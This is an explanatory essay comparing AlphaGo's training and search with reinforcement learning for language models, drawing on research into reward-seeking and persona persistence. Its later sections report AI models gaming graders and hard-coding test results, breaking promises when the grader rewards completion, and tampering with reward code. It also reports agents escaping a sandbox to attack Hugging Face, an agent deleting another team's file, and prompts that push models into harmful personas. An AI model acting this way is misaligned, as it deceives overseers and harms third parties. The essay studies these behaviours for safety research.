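By 2017, a network that evaluated each position once, without search, was nearly as strong as the whole 2015 system with search. Part of this improvement came from training on search results and part from a better network design. In a separate comparison, two changes to the architecture each added roughly 600 rating points. With search, the 2017 network was far stronger than any human, but on its own it was probably still weaker than the best humans. If a top professional is rated about 3,700, the network alone would win only about one game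 in 40.

These numbers also don't cleanly separate the weights from search. AlphaGo Zero's raw network plays without search, but its strength comes from trillions of search simulations run during training. A rating for the weights alone therefore measures what the network learned in training, including the results of a good deal of search.

### Learning Go without any search

A network can also learn Go without search during training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, January 2026) introduced QZero, which started from random play and used no human games. Liu and Wang trained it for five months on seven graphics processors that were several years old.

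QZero's network estimates a value Q(s, a) for every move a in position s. The policy follows directly from these values:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

This has the same form as the ideal RLHF policy, with Q in place of the reward, α in place of β, and a reference policy that considers all moves equally likely. Training uses the network's own estimates for the next position s′ to improve its estimate for the current one, with the target

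r − Σ_b π(b | s′) [Q(s′, b) − α log π(b | s′)]

The reward r is zero until the game ends. The sum has a minus sign before it because the opponent moves next, and the opponent's gain is the player's loss. The logarithm favours varied play.

The estimates are random at first, so the network can learn nothing useful from them. In all three of Liu and Wang's attempts to start this way, the network's outputs became identical and training never recovered. When they instead trained first on the actual results of finished games, all three attempts succeeded.

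QZero, playing without search against people on an online platform, settled at 5 dan, which the researchers estimate as 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo without search, which they put at about 2,200. The 2016 paper gives 1,517 for its imitation network. The reinforcement-learning network's results against that network and Pachi suggest a rating of about 1,600 to 1,750, so QZero may be stronger than either network. It would still win only about one game in 100 against the single-machine AlphaGo with search. Ratings from a public platform may also not match those from DeepMind's tournaments.

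Search is therefore not necessary for learning to play Go well, though every superhuman result described here used it. QZero was still improving steadily when Liu and Wang reported their results, and nobody yet knows how strong its method could become with as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, which used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate games. QZero's method is also closer than AlphaGo Zero's to ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, which likewise learns from the policy's own choices without searching for better ones.

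### Did AlphaGo learn while it played Lee Sedol?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind's chief executive reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). The available evidence suggests that AlphaGo did not learn from Lee during the match, even though it had originally learned by playing.

According to the 2016 paper, AlphaGo updates the visit counts and values in its search tree during a game, along with a store of recent moves that makes the rollouts more realistic. After each move, it keeps the part of the tree below the move played and discards the rest, and it continues searching while the opponent thinks. This information helps AlphaGo play the current game but does not change its networks' weights.

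The evidence that AlphaGo's weights stayed fixed during the Seoul match is indirect. After the fourth game, a journalist asked whether DeepMind had switched to a weaker version. The AI researcher Alex Irpan, who wrote about each game as it happened, records the reply that it was the same distributed version as before. The question was about the number of machines, so the answer doesn't strictly rule out a change to the weights. Better evidence comes from 2017, when Silver and colleagues matched AlphaGo Zero against what they call the exact version that had defeated Lee, which implies that there was one version and that DeepMind had kept it. Retraining between games would also have achieved little, because, by Irpan's account, Hassabis said that even thousands of Lee's games would barely affect a system trained on millions.

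The fourth game shows what a fixed network means in practice. AlphaGo was well ahead when Lee played an unexpected stone at move 78. In the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Chris Maddison, who had worked on AlphaGo, said the program had given that move a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, but its estimated chance of winning did not fall until around move 87. It then made several moves that even beginners could see were poor, and eventually resigned.

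If the one in ten thousand was the policy network's prior probability, the search formula may explain how AlphaGo could overlook the move. After 10,000 simulations of the position, an untried move with that prior has a bonus of only 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Irpan thinks the poor moves that followed also came from the search. AlphaGo judged its chances by playing against itself, and once every sensible continuation seemed to lose, it chose gambles that worked only if the opponent missed something obvious. He admits this is informed guesswork.

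Three months later, DeepMind's Aja Huang suggested two possible causes in a talk: the right answer might have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network might have been trained on too few similar positions. Notes on the talk in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* record that the latest version answered move 78 correctly. The note-taker understood that DeepMind had mostly just trained it more. In a later interview carried by TechYes, Hassabis said of the general difficulty, "It's not like a traditional program where you just fix a bug". The developers had to get the system to explore the part of the game it had not learned.

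During game four, AlphaGo revised its assessment of the position as its search tree changed, but it could not repair the weakness in its networks. Later training repaired it in a new version. Similarly, a chatbot can revise its answer when a user points out a mistake, but it cannot change its weights during the conversation.

### Weaknesses that training leaves behind

Lee found his move under pressure in a single game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues later looked for such weaknesses systematically in KataGo, a strong open-source program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than nine games in ten against KataGo with enough search to make it superhuman. Ordinary amateurs could beat this opponent, but it had learned to create a kind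 of position that KataGo consistently misjudged. A strong human player could learn the method and use it without a computer.

This attack would hardly work against a program that learned from its losses as it played. KataGo's weights were fixed, so the attacker could exploit the same mistake in every game. More search made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it, because the search relied on the network's faulty evaluations of the same positions.

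Retraining helped only partly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested versions of KataGo that had practised against such attacks, as well as a different network architecture. The extra training protected against the known attack, but newly trained opponents found other ways to win, some of them variations on the original. Self-play had made KataGo very strong against opponents that play like it, but even with an exact reward, it did not guarantee sound play in positions that such opponents never create. A language model's training also covers only some of the situations that people can put it in, and there are far more possible conversations than Go positions.

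### Comparing the two point by point

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Result of the game, exact | Result of the game, exact | Learned from human preferences, or a program's check of the answer |
| Task | One game | One game | Almost anything people write about |
| Human data | About 30 million positions | None | Trillions of tokens, plus example answers and comparisons |
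| Starting point for reward training | Imitation of human players | Random weights | Pre-trained model, usually after SFT |
| Extra computation during use | Tree search | Tree search | Written-out reasoning, sometimes many sampled answers |
| Changes during use | Search tree | Search tree | Context and activations |

An exact reward lets training continue for a long time without the over-optimisation that an imperfect reward model can cause. A Go program that wins more games really is better at beating the opponents it trains against. RLVR comes closest to this among the methods for language models, but a program that checks mathematical answers covers only a small part of what people want from a chatbot. They also want advice and essays, which have no equivalent of Go's final score.

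Go also provides a useful reward from the start of training. Even two players making random moves eventually finish a game, and one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. A language model with random weights would produce random tokens, almost never solve a problem, and receive the same reward every time. This is why pre-training matters much more for language models. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, began reinforcement learning from a pre-trained base model. Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right, since a player wins roughly half its games against an equal, whereas developers of language models have to choose problems of suitable difficulty by hand or by program.

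It is harder to compare how far reinforcement learning moved each system from human behaviour. AlphaGo Zero had no human policy to stay close to, and it came to favour corner sequences that were previously unknown. Yet it also rediscovered many standard ones. Although it became much stronger, its larger network's preferred move still matched a professional's choice in 51.3% of test positions, compared with 54.3% for a network trained directly on human games. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a mathematics model, reinforcement learning changed the preferred next token at about 4% of positions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Go figures, because spelling and grammar leave little choice about many tokens, but it fits the general pattern that reward training starts close to a language model's earlier policy and usually stays fairly close.

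Written-out reasoning is the nearest thing most language models have to AlphaGo's search. Both use extra computation on a problem without changing the weights. An answer of 6,200 tokens, the average in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, requires about 6,200 runs of the network, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training searches used about 1,600 simulations per move. However, more of the method of deliberation is stored in a language model's weights than in AlphaGo's. DeepMind's programmers wrote AlphaGo's rules for exploring the tree, counting visits and averaging values, whereas a language model's weights determine how it tries an approach, detects an error and starts again.

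Tree search also suits Go better than conversation, because a Go program knows exactly which position follows each move and its value network can judge an unfinished game fairly well. A language model can't know how a user will respond, or what a web page will contain before the model opens it, and half of an argument is difficult to judge. Sampling many complete answers and letting a program pick the correct one is closer to AlphaGo's search. When developers then fine-tune the model on the answers that passed, as DeepSeek did for R1, they store the results of extra computation in the weights, much as AlphaGo Zero's training did. But this method can only select answers that the model can produce, and no tree search directs the sampling towards promising lines.

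### Is a reward model like a value network?

A reward model and a value network are both neural networks that take in a situation and return a single number, and training or search then favours whatever makes that number high. The value network predicts a result that the rules of Go will later decide, whereas RLHF tries to increase the reward model's score itself. If the value network wrongly rates a position as winning, the program can play on, lose, and use the loss to correct the network. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to confident empty phrases, training reinforces them, and nothing in that training run shows that the scores are wrong.

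The reward model is more like Go's scoring rule than AlphaGo's value network, but unlike the reward model, the scoring rule is exact. The value network is more like the additional network in PPO, which predicts from a partial answer how much reward the complete one will earn. AlphaGo also needed its value network during every game, whereas developers normally use the reward model in training and leave it out of the released chatbot.

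AlphaGo's value network resembles a language model's reward model in one respect. Both learn from a limited set of examples, and optimising against either one tends to find its errors. AlphaGo's search looked for positions that the value network rated highly, so it was more likely to choose a position if the network overrated it. Similarly, a language model can drift towards answers that its reward model overrates. AlphaGo's rollouts gave some protection because they evaluated the same positions by a separate method and made different errors.

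### An AlphaGo trained on human players

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested imagining an AlphaGo trained on human players. If it kept its exact reward but played against people instead of itself, it would learn whatever wins against people, which might include making the board complicated when the opponent is short of time. If it could also send messages, distracting the opponent into losing would earn the same +1 as a win through good play. The real AlphaGo could not learn to do this because it could only place stones and trained against versions of itself. A language model produces text that people read, and when their judgements provide the reward, training can reinforce text that influences those judgements as well as text that helps.

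If AlphaGo had learned from experts' immediate approval of each move, it would have been less likely to make two of its moves in the second game against Lee. One was a late move that gave up points, and Irpan reports that many commentators called it a mistake. AlphaGo's objective was to win by any margin, so it could give up points if this made the win more certain, and it won the game. The other was move 37, which went against conventional ideas about good play, according to Maddison, but which people later came to admire.

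RLHF is more like this imaginary AlphaGo than the real one, because it rewards the answers people prefer when they read them. Preference can be a good guide when people can easily recognise a good answer, such as a clear summary of a short text, but it is a worse guide when the best answer looks wrong at first. Like the scoring rule of Go, a program that checks only the final answer doesn't penalise an unfamiliar way of reaching it, so RLVR avoids this problem.

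## Does a trained model pursue the reward that shaped it?

Training on people's preferences yields a model whose answers people tend to prefer, and training with an automatic checker yields one whose answers tend to pass. In reinforcement learning (RL), reward selects the policy almost by definition, meaning that some answers become more likely because they earned reward. It is a separate claim that the policy aims at reward, such as approval or a high score, and would follow the reward over the task if the two conflicted. That claim could be true of one model and false of another, or true of the same model in programming tasks and false in ordinary conversation.

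Ordinary behaviour rarely settles the matter. Suppose a model writes a sorting function and a program runs ten tests on it. If the tests are good, a model that aims at a working function and a model that aims at passing the tests will both write a working function. They part ways only when the tests are bad, or when the model has reason to think so. ("Aims at" refers here to what the model's choices depend on, and implies nothing about feelings.)

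### Reward as a multiplier

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of systems trained by policy gradient. He reasoned that the reward affects only the size and direction of the step in a policy-gradient update. The network's input is the text in its context, which in ordinary RLHF never includes the reward model's score. After release, the same weights give the same probabilities whether or not anything computes a reward.

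Training favours policies that earn reward, but the trained policy doesn't necessarily seek reward, because training equally favours whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the updates equally favour reaching the goal, approaching red objects and getting reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected animals for spreading their genes but didn't produce animals that try to spread them as widely as possible. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin and it learned to run to the right.

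Turner's account of what models learn instead is a conjecture. He thinks that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will mostly acquire dispositions related to rubbish and bins. On his account, the robot would have no reason to press its own reward button, even if it understood what the button did, because pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer collects rubbish. None of this follows from the policy gradient. Which computations an update strengthens in a large network, and by how much, is an empirical question, and Turner says he isn't certain that his description is right.

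Under certain conditions, some RL algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these conditions fail in practice, because a real agent never tries most of the actions open to it. The same limit applies to the earlier examples of problems that a model never solves, since training can't reinforce an answer the model never samples.

Turner restricted the argument to model-free methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy using the actions it has tried and do not plan with a model of the world. The argument does not cover AIXI, an idealised agent that by definition plans for maximum reward. He agreed that AIXI would seize control of its reward signal. AlphaGo is less clear, because its search explicitly compares moves by how likely they are to win. Turner did not expect that kind of search to produce a reward optimiser, and guessed that the outcome depends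 on how much of the computation is search during use. A language model has no built-in search, but it can compare plans in its written reasoning, and could do so by their likely score.

### Cheating with and without a grader in mind

A language model given a programming task may cheat by hard-coding the outputs that the tests expect instead of writing the function. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many people thought such cases refuted Turner.

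Turner later replied that the term covers two different things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes the reward. Given the choice, it would take the reward without doing the task rather than do the task unrewarded. He says his claim was only ever about reward optimisation, and that nearly all observed cheating is specification gaming.

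The distinction is sound, although it leaves out models that reason about their grader without tampering with anything. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from what he calls reward-seeking, in which the model actively reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Either can occur without the other:

| | Reasons about what will score well | Does not |
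|---|---|---|
| **Unintended behaviour** | Concludes that hard-coding the test results will score higher, and does so | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points |
| **Intended behaviour** | Considers hard-coding, expects a grader to catch it, and writes the function | Writes the function |

A model that writes the function only because it predicts that its work will be checked looks just like one that simply does the task. Meinke expects the first model to misbehave once it predicts that there is no grader or that the grader is easy to fool.

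Højmark and colleagues similarly define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that seek approval as an end in itself and models that seek it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. It is much broader than Turner's reward optimisation, so finding reward-seeking in a model doesn't show that Turner was wrong.

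The evidence on tampering supports Turner so far. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers tried to lead Claude in stages to alter its own reward function, and it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. But Turner concedes that there is no comparable evidence on models that choose actions for reward without tampering. He also points out that written reasoning is ambiguous. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may loosely mean doing well, or it may be reproducing a pattern from pre-training text about AI.

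### How reward could become the aim

Turner's original argument assumed that a system early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. He has since withdrawn that step for language models. Pre-training text includes plenty of discussion of RL and of AI systems that chase reward, so a model can produce reasoning about its grader before RL begins. If that reasoning tends to precede answers that score well, the policy gradient makes it more likely, as it would any other text. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a model that both tries to influence the reward signal itself and chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

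The writer Gwern Branwen objected that systems which learn from their own history can come to track reward, even if their training was model-free. For example, in a game of ten pulls, one of two levers, chosen at random at the start, gives a reward of 1 per pull and the other gives 0. A policy that ignores past rewards averages 5 per game. A policy that stays with a lever that gave a reward, and otherwise switches, averages 9.5. If the network receives past rewards as input, training favours the second policy. The trained weights then contain a procedure for following reward, which works in a new game without any change to the weights.

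This can be proved for the lever game, because no policy can do well in it without using the reward. The claim that the same thing happens in language models is a conjecture. But an agent that runs tests, reads the results and tries again has something close to a reward in its context, and developers train agents on many tasks like this.

Another argument is that pursuing reward may be the simplest rule that fits everything a model has learned to do. Mathematics, programming and conversation call for different behaviour, but working out what the grader checks and supplying it succeeds in all of them. Højmark and colleagues expect more RL to make models more likely to discover this strategy, and models that know more about their own situation to discover it sooner. A policy that always gives the answer the grader scores highest earns at least as much reward as one that follows the developer's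 intentions. That training finds such a policy, rather than a collection of habits that score nearly as well, is again a conjecture.

### The spread of traits during training

Researchers have recently tried to replace some of these conjectures with measurable quantities. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation from evolutionary biology also describes how traits spread during RL. A trait can be any property of an answer, such as its length or a mention of the grader.

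A simple form of the equation follows from the reweighting described earlier, with w(y) for the factor by which training multiplies the probability of answer y. If z(y) measures how much of the trait answer y has, its average changes from E[z] to E[wz]/E[w], so

change in E[z] = E[wz]/E[w] − E[z] = Cov(w, z) / E[w]

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to earn more reward than answers without it. The trait then becomes more common, whether or not it contributed to the reward.

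The three answers A, B and C from the earlier example have probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. If the trait is an apologetic opening that appears in 10% of A answers, 20% of B answers and 80% of C answers, then 16% of all answers have it before training. With β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and training raises the share to 29%, although the reward does not depend on apologies. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a real network, an update also affects answers outside the sample through the shared weights, so the equation's estimates could have been inaccurate. In the models they trained with GRPO, the estimates closely tracked the measured frequency of the traits.

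Reasoning about the grader is also a trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The essay *Physics of RL* discusses one possible pressure, with the hypothesis that RL on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

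An invented example shows why variety in training environments could matter. For every ordinary attempt at a task, a model initially uses a local trick 0.01 times and reward-seeking 0.0001 times. The trick works in only one environment, while reward-seeking works in all of them. Each training step multiplies the relative frequency of a strategy that works by 1.01. After 1,000 steps in a single environment, the model uses the trick 210 times and reward-seeking 2.1 times for every ordinary attempt, so the trick accounts for more than 98% of its behaviour. If the 1,000 steps are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick is reinforced for only 100 steps and reaches a relative frequency of 0.027. Reward-seeking is reinforced for all 1,000 steps and still reaches 2.1, so the model uses it about two thirds of the time.

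In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

However, a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well across environments too, and arithmetic isn't reward-seeking. The same goes for doing what the user asked. On this reasoning, varied training helps reward-seeking to displace only narrow tricks. If doing what the user asked starts at a relative frequency of 0.1 and gets as much reward as reward-seeking in every environment, it stays a thousand times as common, however varied the training. Reward-seeking can catch up only if it gets more reward, for instance because some graders reward the wrong thing. If its frequency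 grew by a factor of 1.012 per step instead of 1.01, it would draw level after about 3,500 steps.

The result also depends on the model that enters RL. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics like those in the earlier example, where B crowded out the equally good C. A developer who makes reasoning about graders rarer before RL may therefore greatly affect what RL reinforces.

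### Giving o3 false beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and transcripts that treated claims about the grader as fact, because a capable model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on that information, so the model had no example to imitate.

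If a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials. In the main experiments, they therefore gave the grader and some other authority opposite preferences, and trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. Let R₁ be how often the model uses double quotation marks when the grader prefers them and users prefer single ones, and R₂ how often it does so when the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

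gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. Most of the preferences concerned programming style, where neither choice is wrong.

The researchers first checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

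They then applied it to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different points in one RL run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to widen from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though more strongly in some evaluations than in others. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so RL had apparently made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to the documents in general.

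Another test involved honesty. The model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
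|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. The model became mostly honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. That honesty seems to have depended on what the grader rewarded, since the same documents said the leadership favoured completion.

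The differences are large and based on about 300 samples for each rate, but they come from one run by one developer, and the released o3 also had safety training. The researchers can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured one authority. The results also don't meet Turner's criterion for a reward optimiser. In the honesty test, the model earned its supposed reward by completing the task, and it did not interfere with the reward signal. The experiment does show that a model's choices can come to depend heavily on what it believes about its grader, and that this dependence can grow during RL.

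Højmark and colleagues summarise evidence that Anthropic found inside its models. In about 5% of sampled RL episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the activations away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the model was using the representation to earn reward.

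*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. It did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that RLVR always produces reward-seeking.

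Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, makes the stronger claim that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He points to a July 2026 incident in which, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Meinke argues that training surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have come up with the attack as a way to get a high score. A general habit of breaking rules, learned in training, might also explain the attack, but the messages about the scorer fit his explanation better.

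### The same cheating with different results

The way training presents cheating also affects what a model learns from it. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task properly.

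The Anthropic researchers then changed the training prompt to tell the model that the cheating was permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but it showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe the technique as a partial remedy, because models trained this way can still generalise badly.

The grader rewarded the cheat equally under both prompts, so only the context differed. Context can affect how an update carries over to other answers through the shared weights. Cheating against the user's wishes probably has more in common with other kinds of dishonesty than permitted cheating does, because permitted cheating is also a way of following instructions. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Even if it is wrong, the result shows that the reward alone does not determine what a model learns.

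Learning to cheat can also make a model more responsive to its grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking shifted towards those preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

After training, a model's context still affects whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on teams totalling 20,111 agents, built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round, whereas 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with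 32% of agents that had seen nothing).

Nearly all the agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. The difference shows that they responded to what the checker would accept. But agents that cared only about acceptance should have avoided the rejected cheat, so much of their cheating looks like imitation of the text in front of them, which is what pre-training teaches.

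### How often current models cheat

Cheating remains common in tests of the latest models, but the rates vary widely. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

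| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be noise. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. All these developers use RL, so RL does not inevitably produce a high rate of cheating. The rates do not show which part of each company's training made the difference.

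They also do not measure reward-seeking, because an agent that never considers its grader and an agent that expects a grader to catch it would both score close to zero. To tell them apart, someone would have to change what each agent believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, or observe how each behaves when it is confident nobody will check.

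## How hard is trained behaviour to override or undo?

Someone can try to change a trained behaviour by giving the model instructions, which leaves the weights alone, or by training the weights further. A behaviour that resists one method may not resist the other. For example, a chatbot could stay polite whatever a user tells it but become rude after a short round of fine-tuning.

### One set of weights, many characters

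People of every kind wrote the pre-training text, and a model predicts it better if it can tell what kind of person is writing. The weights therefore enable the model to continue text as many different characters, and the context determines which one it uses. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), base models used the same weights to continue from different descriptions of a man called Alex, each followed by a situation beginning "If Alex…". One description made him coldly intent on causing harm, and another gave him a strong ethical compass.

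A simplified formula shows what instructions do. If c stands for a character, then

P(next token | context) = Σ_c P(c | context) × P(next token | c, context)

Suppose that, without instructions, a model gives its usual assistant character a probability of 0.999 and a villain 0.001. (The figures are invented, and a network doesn't keep a literal list of characters.) A company or user then adds a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, whose wording is 10,000 times more likely in a text about the villain than in one about the assistant. The odds in the villain's favour rise from 1:999 to about 10:1, a probability of about 0.91. Post-training can counter this by making the villain much less likely at the outset, or by teaching the assistant to decline such a role.

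Post-trained models keep much of the range of behaviour they learned in pre-training. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers wrote opposing system prompts for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", and kept those for which enough pairs of prompts moved the model's score for the trait by at least 50 points out of 100. But *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) reports that models struggle with some roles, such as a six-year-old or a weak student, because they slip back into articulate, knowledgeable answers.

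Milder changes of context have smaller effects. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models have a stable personality under neutral conditions, with consistently low neuroticism. Placing them in an imagined bar, office or home shifted their personality scores by a limited amount, although systems that use models as agents were less stable.

### How far a prompt moves trained traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models at OpenAI with the same amount of RL. For one model, 5% of the training data consisted of realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They then put a description of a character before the test conversations and averaged the scores on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better.

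| Character in the prompt | Ordinary RL | RL with trait data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives harmful mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |

The bad adviser prompt lowered the ordinary model's score by nearly two thirds and the trait-trained model's by about a quarter. The careful adviser prompt raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait training had not made the model unresponsive to instructions in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this pattern selective persistence. The persistence was only partial, since the trait-trained model with the bad adviser prompt still did worse than the ordinary model with no prompt. The trait data also included health conversations, so these evaluations were close to the model's training data.

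Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, compared 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, by changing the models' activations instead of using prompts. For each trait, they computed the average difference in activations between answers that showed it and answers that didn't, then added multiples of this difference as the model wrote. Sycophancy, hallucination and sarcasm were weak by default and easy to strengthen. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were already strong and hardly rose further. But a trait that scores 90 out of 100 has little room to rise, and the researchers did not try to weaken any traits, so the results show the models' defaults but not how hard they are to override.

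Gpt-oss-20b refused to write the "evil" answers needed to extract a direction for that trait. Adding the direction from a fine-tuned version of the model to the original produced the trait anyway, though some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. Post-training had apparently suppressed the behaviour without removing the model's capacity for it.

Training can also give a prompt an unusually strong effect on a model's behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model whose training had linked unsafe behaviour to an invented word. Adding the word to the system prompt raised the model's scores for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism on a multiple-choice personality test from low to near the top of the scale. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, while openness barely changed.

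### Drifting back towards the pre-trained distribution

Further training can undo earlier training faster than one might expect. Ji, Wang and colleagues explain this with an argument from data compression in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024).

A good predictor is also a good compressor. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The next-token loss is this code length in different units, so training a model amounts to finding a short code for its training data. If one model has to compress a huge dataset and a small one, it shortens the total code most by fitting the huge one. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that puts its resources into a city before its villages.

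Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller post-training data and D₃ a little new data that disturbs the model. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, their theorem states that, up to a constant factor,

dγ₂/dl ≈ k × dγ₁/dl, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

With 5 trillion tokens of pre-training data and 5 billion of post-training data, the ratio k is 1,000, so the new data would worsen the model's fit to the post-training data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the same force stretches the weaker one further.

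The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model is trained on all three collections together. But developers train on one collection after another, which gives the latest data more influence than its size suggests. The argument is therefore more useful for explaining why post-training is the more fragile stage than for predicting how much more fragile it is.

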